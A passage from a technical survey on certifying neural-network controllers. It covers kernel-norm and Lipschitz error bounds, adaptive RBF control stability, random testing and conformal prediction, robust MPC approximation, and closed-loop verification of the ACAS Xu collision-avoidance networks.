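All of these guarantees depend on Γ, which can't be determined from data alone. The norm of the interpolating network never exceeds that of f, so finite data give only a lower bound. In the two-point example, the data rule out any Γ below 1.12 but are consistent with 2, 10 or 1,000. Increasing Γ from 2 to 10 raises the error bound halfway between the points from 0.29 to 1.73.

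According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), engineers can often bound how fast a physical quantity changes, but not its RKHS norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper it builds on, reviews the standard mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds no practically relevant case in which anyone has used them to derive a numerical bound from realistic prior knowledge.

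The norm limit is also a stronger assumption than a limit on the Lipschitz constant. For a Gaussian kernel, a norm of at most Γ implies that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most Γ/σ, but a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have an infinite norm. Every function in the Gaussian space is smooth, so |x| has an infinite norm, as does any lookup table whose slope jumps between cells.

Even a smooth function can have an infinite norm in the Gaussian kernel's space. Maddalena and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel in their two-dimensional test, with the function x₁² − x₂² + 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. They computed the norm of an interpolant through noise-free samples and multiplied it by a safety factor to get Γ = 196.1. But any function in the Gaussian space has a unique smooth extension to the whole plane, and that extension never exceeds the function's norm. This polynomial is its own extension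 and grows without limit, so its norm is infinite and no value of Γ is valid. The computed intervals may well still contain the function, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Fiedler and colleagues studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on a running machine and try only settings that a kernel bound predicts to be safe. In their simulations, an invalid norm limit Γ led to significant safety violations. They also found that most implementations replace the theory's scaling factor with a constant, usually 2, which loses the guarantee even if Γ is valid.

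Several groups estimate the norm from samples. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) interpolate f on finer and finer sets of points and track the network's norm as it levels off. For Matérn kernels, which are less smooth than Gaussians, they prove how fast the norm must level off if f is somewhat smoother than the space requires. One of their algorithms fits a curve to the norms and extrapolates to infinitely many points. Another aims for an upper bound by adding up the remaining increases.

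The estimates are very close wherever the true norm is known. For sin(2πx) and the roughest Matérn kernel, the true norm is 4.49880, and the algorithms gave 4.49859 and 4.49873. The second estimate is 0.002% too low, although Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always provided an upper bound. A small safety factor would cover that gap, but there is no proof of how large the factor must be for other functions. Wenzel and colleagues concede that their algorithms are partly heuristic, since a theorem about infinitely many points guarantees nothing for finitely many.

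They also tried the method on a predictive control law for a chemical reactor with two states, and estimated the law's norm at 46. The resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points of a test grid. But control laws of this type often have creases where a constraint becomes active, and a crease makes the norm infinite for this kernel in two dimensions. If this law has a crease, the interpolants' norms would keep growing, but perhaps too slowly to notice. The method also needs noise-free samples and few inputs, and it does not yet cover the Gaussian kernel.

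*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) offers a probabilistic overestimate of the norm instead. Other recent work, including *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), still assumes a limit on the norm is given. In *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026) build a controller on the noise-free bound and say that finding a reliable but not overly cautious limit is an open problem.

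Fiedler and colleagues drop Γ. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses the kernel model only to choose promising settings and relies on a known Lipschitz constant and a noise limit for safety. This is the better choice for most certificates because an engineer can at least argue for a Lipschitz constant from physics. Neither assumption is necessary if the reference function is a table or a formula.

### Weights that change during operation

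In adaptive control, the network keeps learning while it controls the system, so there is no fixed function to certify. The proof has to cover the learning rule and the system together.

The simplest case is a system ẋ = f(x) + u with an unknown function f and a command u. The state x should follow a target x_d(t), and the tracking error is s = x − x_d. Suppose that some ideal but unknown weights w* bring the RBF network close to f, so that f(x) = w*ᵀφ(x) + e with |e| ≤ ε. The controller uses its current weights ŵ to cancel f and adds a correction with gain k:

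u = ẋ_d − ks − ŵᵀφ(x)

Substituting this into the system, with w̃ = w* − ŵ for the error in the weights, gives:

ṡ = −ks + w̃ᵀφ + e

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that here combines the tracking error and the weight error:

V = ½s² + w̃ᵀw̃/(2γ)

Let the weights change at the rate γsφ, where γ sets the learning speed. Then w̃ changes at −γsφ, and the two terms that contain the unknown w̃ cancel:

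dV/dt = s(−ks + w̃ᵀφ + e) − s·w̃ᵀφ = −ks² + se ≤ −|s|(k|s| − ε)

V therefore falls whenever |s| exceeds ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and k = 5, that threshold is 0.02. A higher gain k lowers the threshold but also amplifies sensor noise and requires larger commands. The cancellation works because the network is linear in its weights. If the centres and widths also adapted, extra terms would remain.

### Dead zones and leakage

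The inequality does not prove that the tracking error ends up below ε/k, because V can rise when the error is below that bound. The learning rule also keeps adjusting the weights there, in response to what may be only approximation error. The weights can then drift while the tracking looks good, until the tracking error suddenly grows.

A dead zone stops learning while s is inside the band [−ε/k, ε/k]. Both V and the learning rule use s_d in place of s, where s_d is the amount by which s lies outside the band, with the same sign as s. Then dV/dt is at most −k·s_d² outside the band and zero inside it. V never rises, so the weights stay bounded, and the tracking error converges to the band. But the engineer has to know ε to set the width of the dead zone. If the true approximation error is larger than the ε used, the weights can drift again.

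Leakage avoids this by constantly pulling the weights towards zero, at the rate γ(sφ − λŵ). A similar calculation gives

dV/dt ≤ −cV + ε²/(2k) + ½λ‖w*‖²

where c is the smaller of k and λγ. V therefore falls until it is roughly the constant terms divided by c, and stays near or below that level. This property is called ultimate boundedness. With k = 5, ε = 0.1, γ = 500, λ = 0.01 and ideal weights of length 2, the tracking error eventually falls to about 0.09 or less, compared with 0.02 for the dead zone. The controller can run without knowing ε, but nobody can calculate the final error without it.

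### Staying where the centres are

The limit |e| ≤ ε holds only in the region that the centres cover. Three widths beyond the last centre, that centre's unit has an activation of only 0.011, so the network outputs almost nothing and the error is nearly the whole of f. The proof therefore risks being circular, because it shows that V falls only while the state stays in the region, and it relies on V falling to keep the state there.

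A bound on the starting conditions removes the circularity. For the dead-zone controller with the same numbers, all weights starting at zero and a starting error of 0.1, s_d starts at 0.08 and V starts at ½ × 0.08² + 2²/1,000 = 0.0072. Since V never rises, |s_d| can't exceed √(2 × 0.0072) = 0.12, which limits the tracking error to 0.14. If the centres cover everything within 0.14 of the target's path, the state never leaves the region where ε is valid. The calculation again needs a limit on the length of w*.

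*Dynamic Structure Neural Networks for Stable Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Fabri and Kadirkamanathan, 1994) adds sliding control as a safeguard, a term that pushes the state back towards the target with a fixed strength, whatever the size of the error. If the push is at least as strong as the unmodelled part of f, it gives dV/dt ≤ −ks² and needs no dead zone. It also works outside the covered region if f can be bounded there. However, an ideal sliding term switches direction every time s changes sign, which can make the command chatter.

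*Variable Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Kadirkamanathan and Billings, 1999) instead maps the whole unbounded state space into a box and places the centres there. The mapped state can never leave the box, but distant states end up so close together that the network can barely distinguish them.

### Networks that add and remove units

A full grid with ten centres per axis needs 10,000 units for four state variables and a million for six. A machine usually visits only a small part of the state space, and because Gaussians act locally, units centred far from that part contribute almost nothing.

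Liu and colleagues start with a few units on a coarse grid. If the modelling error exceeds the required accuracy, the network adds centres from a finer grid, for instance with half the spacing, but only near the current state. If the error is below the requirement, it removes the finest grid. A minimum time must pass between changes so that the weights can adjust. The choice of width is a compromise, because narrow units overlap less and learn more independently, while wide units produce a smoother function.

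Each change in structure also changes the ideal weights, so V can jump, and frequent jumps could cancel the progress made between them. *Variable Neural Adaptive Robust Control* includes these changes in its stability proof by treating the controller as a switched system, one that moves between several sets of equations. *Variable structure neural network based direct adaptive robust control of uncertain systems* (Lian, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier design whose bumps are raised cosines, which, unlike Gaussians, are exactly zero beyond a certain distance from their centers.

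Lian and colleagues add and remove units to ensure a desired tracking accuracy, which concerns only the states that the system visits. This accuracy does not bound the worst-case error over the domain, because a network can track one path perfectly and still be badly wrong a few basis-function widths away from it.

### When do the weights converge?

A controller can track well even if the network has not learned f. If the target is constant and the state settles, φ(x) settles too. Good tracking then requires only that w̃ᵀφ be near zero, which is one equation in 20 unknown weights.

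The weights converge to w* only if the motion keeps exercising all of them. The standard condition is persistent excitation: there must be a time span T and a number α > 0 such that, starting from any time t,

∫ φφᵀ dt over [t, t + T] ≥ αI

This condition means that every possible combination of weight errors must affect the network's output during every interval of length T. When it holds, the weights converge to w* if ε = 0, and otherwise to a neighbourhood of w* whose size depends on ε and α.

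For Gaussian units, persistent excitation requires the state to keep returning to the neighbourhood of every centre. A unit whose centre is always at least 4σ away adds less than 0.0000002 per second to the excitation integral, so its weight barely changes. If the state repeats a loop, the weights of units along the loop may still converge while the others do not. This requirement conflicts with ordinary operation, because a controller that holds a machine steady provides almost no excitation. Fabri and Kadirkamanathan, in *Neural control of nonlinear systems with composite adaptation for improved convergence*, speed up learning by updating the weights with both the tracking error and the network's estimation error.

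Once the weights have converged, an engineer can freeze them and certify the result like any other fixed network.

### The assumed error bound

The main objection to these stability proofs is that they usually assume ε instead of certifying it. Liu and colleagues, for example, note that more units can make the modelling error arbitrarily small and conclude that it is reasonable to assume a bound. But the approximation theorem gives no ε for a controller with 50 or 500 units. Liu and colleagues also observe that beyond a small number of units, adding more generally reduces the error very little.

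The claim that the errors stay bounded doesn't depend on knowing ε, provided that the state stays in a bounded region. Any continuous f has a finite approximation error there, and leakage works without knowing its value. But this isn't enough to show that a car stays within 20 centimetres of the lane centre, which requires a specific bound. Adding units to the network in response to measured errors, or making a sliding term stronger than necessary, makes a small error more likely but doesn't guarantee a specific bound either.

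A better reply is to calculate ε in advance, which is possible if f has a known Lipschitz constant L. The stability proof requires only that good weights exist. One construction places centres one σ apart on a line, extending several widths beyond the domain, and gives each the weight f(cᵢ)/2.507. The Gaussians add up to almost exactly 2.507 everywhere, so the network's output is a weighted average of values of f at nearby centres. The average distance to those centres is at most 0.84σ, so the error is at most 0.84Lσ, apart from a negligible correction. For L = 2 and ε = 0.1 on [0, 1], about 18 centres inside the domain and a few beyond each end are enough.

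With n inputs, the same argument gives Lσ√n. Four inputs would then require σ = 0.025 and 41 centres per axis, or 2.8 million units inside the domain alone. Knowing how f curves would reduce that number, as would a model of the system that leaves only a small remainder for the network to learn. Without either, a certified ε is realistic for adaptive controllers whose networks have one or two inputs, but it quickly becomes impractical with more.

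## What can be guaranteed when the true function is known only from data?

Measuring a function f at some inputs doesn't limit a network's error at any other input, because f could have a spike of any height between the measured inputs. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption. Assuming a limit on how steep f can be gives an error bound at every input, while an assumption about where future inputs come from gives a bound that holds for most of them.

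### The bound from a Lipschitz constant

Let f have Lipschitz constant K_f and let the network N have K_N, so that the error f − N has a constant of at most K_f + K_N. As in the corner method, the error at any input x is then at most the error at a sample xᵢ plus this constant times the distance between them. This holds for every sample, so the engineer can use whichever gives the smallest result. With yᵢ = f(xᵢ) for the measured values:

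|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ minᵢ [ |yᵢ − N(xᵢ)| + (K_f + K_N)‖x − xᵢ‖ ]

If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.01, the bound grows by 0.01.

*Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) analyses a method of the same name that gives a tighter bound and doesn't need K_N. Each measurement confines f(x) to the interval yᵢ ± K_f‖x − xᵢ‖, so f(x) must lie where all these intervals overlap. Suppose f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and K_f = 2. Then f(0.5) lies between 0 and 1, so the network N(x) = x is wrong by at most 0.5 there, whereas the formula above gives a bound of 1.5. Without noise, no method can give a narrower interval from the same data and assumption, because the interval's upper and lower limits are themselves functions that fit the data and have Lipschitz constant K_f.

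Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the Lipschitz constant of the difference f − N, which can be far smaller than K_f + K_N if the network's slopes are close to those of f. In their one-dimensional example, the largest training error is 0.116, no point of the domain is more than 0.363 from a sample, and the difference has a Lipschitz constant of 0.192. The worst-case error is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363, or about 0.186. The drawback is that this constant depends on the trained network, so it can't be derived from physics, as K_f might be.

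The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of cells does in the corner method, but here each sample is a physical measurement. If K_f + K_N = 3, the error at the samples is 0.01 and the target error is 0.1, every point in the input domain must be within 0.03 of a sample. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and distance is measured in the maximum norm, this takes 17 samples per axis, or 83,521 samples for four inputs and about 24 million for six. Knuth and colleagues therefore claim their bound only on a "trusted domain", made of balls around training points where the network is accurate.

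### Estimating the constant from data

The steepest slope between any two measured points is a lower bound on K_f. The data give no upper bound, because the function could be steeper between samples. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point and constructs only a lower confidence bound. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of their method that estimates K_f from data converges to the true function as the samples fill the domain, but the proof gives no guarantee for a finite data set.

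More assumptions about f make the problem solvable in principle. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that an estimate of the Lipschitz constant from n uniform random samples is too low by more than a margin m. With d inputs, that chance is at most 3 exp(−nκm^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. For four inputs, a margin of 0.1 and κ = 1, reducing this bound to 0.1% takes about 80 million samples.

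Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs of inputs, record the steepest slope between any pair, and repeat this many times. They then fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the recorded slopes and use that limit plus a safety margin as their estimate. The estimate exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability ρ, but only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Their planner needs three such constants, so its guarantee holds with probability ρ³, which is 97% for ρ = 0.99. With finite batches the estimate is an informed guess, because the sampled pairs may miss a small region where the function is much steeper.

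### Distance-aware bounds for neural networks

An error bound is distance-aware if it grows with the distance from the nearest training input. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025), in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, derive such a bound, DAREK, for networks made of splines. A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. DAREK places the knots at training inputs and uses the classical error formula for a polynomial P of degree k that matches f at k + 1 knots:

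|f(x) − P(x)| ≤ M/(k + 1)! · |x − τ₁| · … · |x − τₖ₊₁|

Here τ₁ to τₖ₊₁ are the knots near x, and M bounds the (k + 1)th derivative of f. For a straight line between two knots 0.2 apart and a second derivative of at most 10, the error halfway between the knots is at most 0.05. If f and the line could each have slopes of up to 5, the simple Lipschitz formula would give an error bound of 1 at the same point.

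Real networks do not match the true function at every knot, and they have several layers. DAREK adds the recorded errors at the knots to its bound, interpolating between them. If an inner layer has error u₁, and an outer layer has error u₂ and Lipschitz constant K₂, the total error is at most u₂ + K₂u₁.

In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) replace most of the spline layers with small ReLU networks, one per input. Their method, K-DAREK, rescales the ReLU weights after each training step to keep the Lipschitz constants below a set limit. Without the rescaling, the average error bound in one test rose from 10 to 2,379.

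When both kinds of network were trained on 50 samples of 10cos(x), the true value lay outside the bound at 8.5% of test points for DAREK and 0.27% for K-DAREK. Adding knots beyond the ends of the domain reduced these rates to 1.4% and zero.

But a wide bound makes a low violation rate easy to achieve. In a test on cos(x) with 1,000 samples and about 200 parameters per network, K-DAREK had no violations, but its average bound was 2.07 for a function that only ranges from −1 to 1. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic kernel model, had an average bound of 0.02, but its bounds missed the true value at 36% of the test points. Plain Lipschitz interpolation should do better than both here. The average distance from an input to the nearest of the 1,000 samples is about 0.006, so with K_f = 1 the nearest measurement alone determines the cosine to within about 0.006 on average. K-DAREK's bound is wide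 partly because it measures distance to ten knots instead of to all the samples.

Ataei and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from the training data, and they tested the effect of setting it too low. On noisy samples of 10cos(x), bound violations rose from 1.5% with the full constant to 6.6% with half of it and 44.5% with a tenth. The average bound shrank from 9.0 to 0.5, which made it look more precise even as it became less reliable.

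In another test, the true function had a bump of height 10 inside a gap in the data. K-DAREK's bound contained the true function throughout the gap for all five background functions, with average bounds between 7 and 37. The Gaussian process's bound did so for four of the five, with much narrower bounds, between 0.6 and 2.5.

They also used the bounds to help a simulated car avoid other cars. With the smallest disturbance to the car's acceleration, there were eight collisions in 450 runs (1.8%) with DAREK and five in 450 (1.1%) with K-DAREK, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

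### False knots

The formula for several layers requires f to split into an inner and an outer part, each with a known Lipschitz constant and known errors at the knots. K-DAREK divides the Lipschitz constant equally between its two blocks and attributes all the knot errors to the splines, but knowing a Lipschitz constant for f doesn't justify either choice.

With two or more inputs, DAREK also has a geometric problem, identified in *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026). Each first-layer spline takes a single input. If the knots are the measured points (−1, 0) and (1, 2), one spline has knots at −1 and 1 and the other at 0 and 2. The interpolation bound is then also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where nobody has measured anything. K-DAREK's first block also measures distance one input at a time.

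Ataei and colleagues treat this mainly as a loss of distance-awareness, but it can also make the bound false. For example, a network that outputs zero everywhere fits the function 1 + x₁ − x₂ exactly at both measured points. At (−1, 2), its interpolation bound is zero, but its actual error is 2.

Ataei and colleagues' remedy, drainage, raises the bound in proportion to the distance from the nearest real knot. In a two-dimensional test, the bound rose away from the nearest knot at 84% of points without drainage and at 99.5% with it. But the engineer sets the rate of increase by hand, so the raised bound can still be too small. Ataei and colleagues call drainage a heuristic and suggest replacing it with a Lipschitz bound, which would solve the problem if the Lipschitz constant is valid.

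### Random testing

Random testing requires no assumption about the shape of f. The engineer fixes ε, draws M inputs independently and measures the error at each. If the network violates ε on a share p of inputs, the chance that all M tests are clean is (1 − p)ᴹ. To rule out a share of p or more with confidence 1 − δ, this chance has to be at most δ:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For 99.9% confidence that at most one input in 1,000 violates ε, M is 6,905. For at most one in a million, it is about 6.9 million.

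Zakrzewski used this formula in his 2004 patent application. A general statistical bound that allows for any number of failures would need 6.9 trillion tests to reach a p of one in a million with a δ of one in a million. Requiring every test to pass reduces this to 13.8 million. Raising confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of tests, while making p ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

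M doesn't depend on the number of inputs, whereas the time needed to check a grid grows with it. In Zakrzewski's example, checking a grid with 20 intervals per axis at 20 million points a second takes just under ten days for ten inputs and over 400 billion years for 20 inputs.

He assumes that the engineer can evaluate the reference function at will. If f is known only from data, each test requires a new measurement. At one measurement a minute, 6,905 tests take about five days and 6.9 million take 13 years. Training data can't serve as tests, because the network was fitted to them.

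The 99.9% means that a network with p = 0.001 or worse would pass at most one such test campaign in 1,000. It is not the probability that this network's p is below 0.001, which would require a prior belief about p. Zakrzewski shows that if all values of p are equally likely beforehand, the required M is almost the same, and the chance of a violation on the next input after M clean tests is 1/(M + 2).

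If a test fails, the engineer can raise ε to the largest error observed, and the formula still applies to the same tests. Retraining the network requires a new set of tests. Retraining repeatedly until a network passes also lowers the statistical confidence, because with ten attempts the chance that at least one bad network passes can be as high as 1%.

Even if no tested input violates the error bound ε, large errors can still occur on rare inputs. A controller that runs 100 times a second and violates ε on one input in a million will violate it every 2.8 hours on average.

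### Conformal prediction

The calibration step of conformal prediction takes n measurements not used in training, computes the errors |yᵢ − N(xᵢ)| and sorts them. For a coverage of 1 − α, q is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The interval for a new input is N(x) ± q. With 999 calibration points and 99% coverage, q is the 990th smallest error.

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the new measurement. The proof assumes that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the lowest 990 with probability 99%. The coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network gets a wide interval.

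This probability is an average over inputs and calibration sets. Intervals with 99% coverage could contain every measurement in the easiest 90% of cases but only 90% of the measurements in the hardest 10%. Ataei and colleagues note that conformal prediction lacks distance-awareness at individual points.

Conformal prediction needs less data than random testing because it guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. For 99.9% coverage, 999 calibration points are enough, and q is the largest error among them. But for 37% of such calibration sets, the true coverage is below 99.9%. Setting q to the largest of 6,905 errors reduces that risk to 0.1%.

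### When a controller changes its own inputs

Suppose a network learns the effect of gravity on a pendulum as N(θ) = θ, while the true function is sin θ. The calibration data come from gentle swings, with angles spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, so the 99% interval is about ±0.020. If a new controller swings the pendulum between 0.5 and 1 radian, the error is between 0.021 and 0.159, and coverage falls from 99% to zero.

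Random testing fails in the same way. A controller partly determines which states the system visits, so changing the controller changes the inputs. If the new controller visits no part of the domain more than ten times as often as the tests did, the share of violations can grow at most tenfold. No such limit exists in the pendulum example, because the tests never covered the larger angles. Successive states in a run also depend on one another, which breaks exchangeability even without a new controller. An engineer can avoid this by calibrating on the largest error in each complete run, using independent runs of the final controller.

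A Lipschitz bound still holds at the larger angles. With K_f = 1 and a measurement at 0.5 radians, the bound on the error at 1 radian is 1.02, more than six times the actual error.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound from samples | A valid K_f and a limit on noise | A bound at every input | Measurements grow exponentially with the number of inputs |
| DAREK and K-DAREK | Limits on derivatives and a known split of f into layers | A bound at every input if f really splits that way | Quick to compute, but often wide |
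| Random testing | Test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in use | At most a share p of inputs violates ε, with stated confidence | 6,905 clean tests for one in 1,000 |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration and new points are exchangeable | Average coverage | 999 calibration points for 99.9% |

Kernel bounds resemble the Lipschitz bound but use a limit on the function's norm in place of K_f. A proof that a closed loop is safe needs a bound at every state the system might reach, so it must rely on one of these two bounds and on a physical argument for its constant. Without such an argument, an engineer can still test complete runs of the finished system, but the tests support only a statistical claim about runs under the tested conditions.

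## When does an error bound on the controller make the whole system safe?

When a network replaces a control law, each command it sends equals the original law's command plus an error. If a certificate bounds that error by ε, the system behaves as it would under the original law with a disturbance of up to ε on every command. Whether it stays safe depends on how well the original loop tolerates such disturbances.

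### How command errors add up

Let x be a system's deviation from its target. Suppose that the original law shrinks the deviation to 0.9 of its size at every step, and that a command error e adds e to the next state:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + eₖ, with |eₖ| ≤ 0.05

The effect of each error shrinks to 0.9 of its original size after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on. In the worst case, every error has the maximum size and the same sign, and the effects add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The starting deviation dies out, so the long-run deviation is at most 0.5. If the law shrinks deviations only to 0.99 of their size at each step, the same error bound allows a long-run deviation of up to 5. If it doesn't shrink them at all, the errors can add up without limit.

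The certificate also has to cover every state the loop can reach. Suppose it covers deviations of up to 1. With the factor 0.9, a state in that range moves to at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so it stays in the range. With the factor 0.99, it can move to 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, where the certificate no longer bounds the network's error.

A constant error bound isn't enough to prove that the state settles exactly on the target, because the error has to vanish there. If |e| ≤ 0.05|x|, for instance, the deviation shrinks to at most 0.95 of its previous size at each step and tends to zero. The error of Bemporad's blended network vanishes at the target if no constraint is active there.

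*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) automates the comparison for control laws that a mixed-integer linear program can encode, such as ReLU networks. It compares the network with a baseline law that is slower to compute but known to be stable. The network is also stable if its worst-case error relative to the baseline meets a condition that a solver checks. The case study is a power converter.

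### Predictive control with a built-in tolerance

Model predictive control plans a sequence of commands at each time step but applies only the first. The optimal plan often runs along a limit, such as the highest permitted temperature, where even a tiny command error can break the limit. Robust predictive control avoids this by planning with stricter limits. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε, designs the control law to withstand command errors of that size, and then trains a network that approximates the law with error below ε.

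Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, calculate how much stricter the limits must be. Let L_u bound how much the next state changes per unit of command, and L_x how much it changes per unit of the current state. A command error of ε then shifts the next state by at most L_uε, and n steps ahead the real state can differ from the plan by at most

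rₙ = L_uε · (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹)

The control law keeps the state it plans for step n at least rₙ away from every limit, and every planned command at least ε away from its own limits. The plan must also end in a region around the target where a simpler controller is sure to work. If a plan that meets these conditions exists at the start, one exists at every later step, the state and commands always stay within their limits, and the state settles near the target, within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance.

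The main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose state is four concentrations, each limited to between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. With L_x = 1.11, L_u = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and an allowance of 0.001 for outside disturbances, r₉ is about 0.05. By the end of a ten-step plan, the allowed range of each concentration has therefore shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3 moles per litre.

Longer plans make this much worse. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues needed a planning horizon of 180 steps for another reactor. An error that grows by 11% per step is 140 million times larger after 180 steps. For that reactor, an older design based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated a command error of at most 10⁻⁴¹. Hertneck and colleagues instead assume that some feedback law can pull neighbouring trajectories together, so that deviations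 from the plan shrink over time. This raised the tolerance to 0.0051.

| | Hertneck and colleagues | Alsmeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 4 |
| Hidden layers | 2, 50 and 50 units | 32, 32 and 32 units |
| Tolerance | 0.0051, or 0.3% of the command range | 0.05, or 10% of the command range |
| Training points | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Average time per command, original law | 710 ms | 21 ms |
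| Average time per command, network | 3 ms | 0.6 ms |

Hertneck and colleagues ran the finished network from 34,980 random starting states and checked its error at every step. The error stayed within the tolerance of 0.0051 throughout 99.87% of the runs. From this they conclude, with 99% confidence, that the system is stable and respects its limits from at least 99% of starting states drawn in the same way. Because they tested complete runs of the final controller, the network's influence on its own inputs doesn't invalidate the statistics. But the network exceeded the tolerance in about 45 runs, so 0.0051 is not an error bound for the whole domain. Those runs may still have been safe, but the robust design doesn't guarantee it.

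Alsmeier and colleagues aim to bound the error at every state. They build on *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), which proposed designing the training to meet a chosen error bound instead of checking the bound afterwards. To keep the error within a tolerance of 0.05 when it is at most 0.01 at the training points, and the Lipschitz constants of the control law and the network are 3.15 and 3.5, every state must lie within (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006 of a training point. Covering the reactor's states that densely took the 6.4 million points. The largest error in 100 test runs was 0.00086, far below the tolerance.

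This certificate depends on how reliable its constants are. The network's Lipschitz constant follows from its weights, but the control law's, 3.15, is the steepest slope found at 10,000 sampled states, which is only a lower bound on the true constant. Because the trained network's largest error at the training points was only 0.0014, the bound of 0.05 would still hold for a true constant of up to about 4.6. Alsmeier and colleagues also use a grid to estimate the set of states in which the robust law works.

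The nearby training point must also lie on the same smooth piece of the control law as the state, which is harder to check. If the best plan switches abruptly, say from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, two neighbouring states can have very different commands. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage doesn't rule this out.

Another option is to check the network's output while it runs. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), the network outputs a sequence of commands, and the controller applies a safe candidate instead if that sequence breaks a constraint. This doesn't require a bound on the network's error, but it adds computation at every step and needs an initial safe plan.

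One can also bound the cost of the network's plan instead of the error in its command. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, assume that the plan respects all constraints and costs at most β more than the best plan. If the best plan's cost lies between a‖x‖² and b‖x‖², and each step costs at least q‖x‖², the deviation eventually falls to √(βb/(aq)) or less. With a = q = 1, b = 10 and β = 0.025, this limit is 0.5. Their method for computing β relies partly on random samples of the state, so the bound can fail on a small share of states. They point out that such a bound doesn't establish stability by itself; a loop could keep returning to one of the exceptional states.

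### Where the argument breaks

All these arguments assume that a small error in the network's output causes a small error in the command. This is false if the network scores a list of actions and the software carries out the one with the best score.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers design collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. They model an encounter as a series of random steps and use dynamic programming to calculate a score Q(s, a) for each state s and advisory a. The score is the expected total reward, with a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for alerting the pilot. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

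Where the scores for "turn left" and "turn right" are almost equal, a small error in the scores can change which command the controller outputs. The error in the command is then the full difference between the two turns. If an aircraft flying at 800 feet per second turns left instead of right at 3 degrees per second, after ten seconds it is about 4,100 feet from where it would have been. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have also lost vertical separation.

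A wrong choice near the border may do little harm, because the two advisories are almost equally good there. If every score is within ε of the true one, each choice loses at most 2ε in expected reward, but these losses add up. With ε = 0.01 and a near collision counted as 1, an encounter with 40 decisions could lose 0.8, so a bound on the score error alone guarantees very little. The scores are also averages over random encounters, and a good average doesn't rule out a collision in a particular encounter.

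### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known example. Its designers proposed replacing the lookup table with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the storage. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 units. The software selects one according to the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

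Verification tools now solve every competition instance on these networks, but each property concerns a single evaluation of the network. For example, one property requires the system to command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving such properties doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other after a minute of successive advisories.

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the ACAS Xu neural networks would prevent collisions, under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft using ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory instantly and exactly. The sensors have no noise, and the analysis checks for a collision only once a second.

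They first made the controller finite by rounding the state before it reaches the network, initially to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. A program can then find out what the controller does by running the networks on every rounded state, however large the networks are. The proof works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under each advisory.
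3. Keep only the states in which the networks really would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until some lie more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin.

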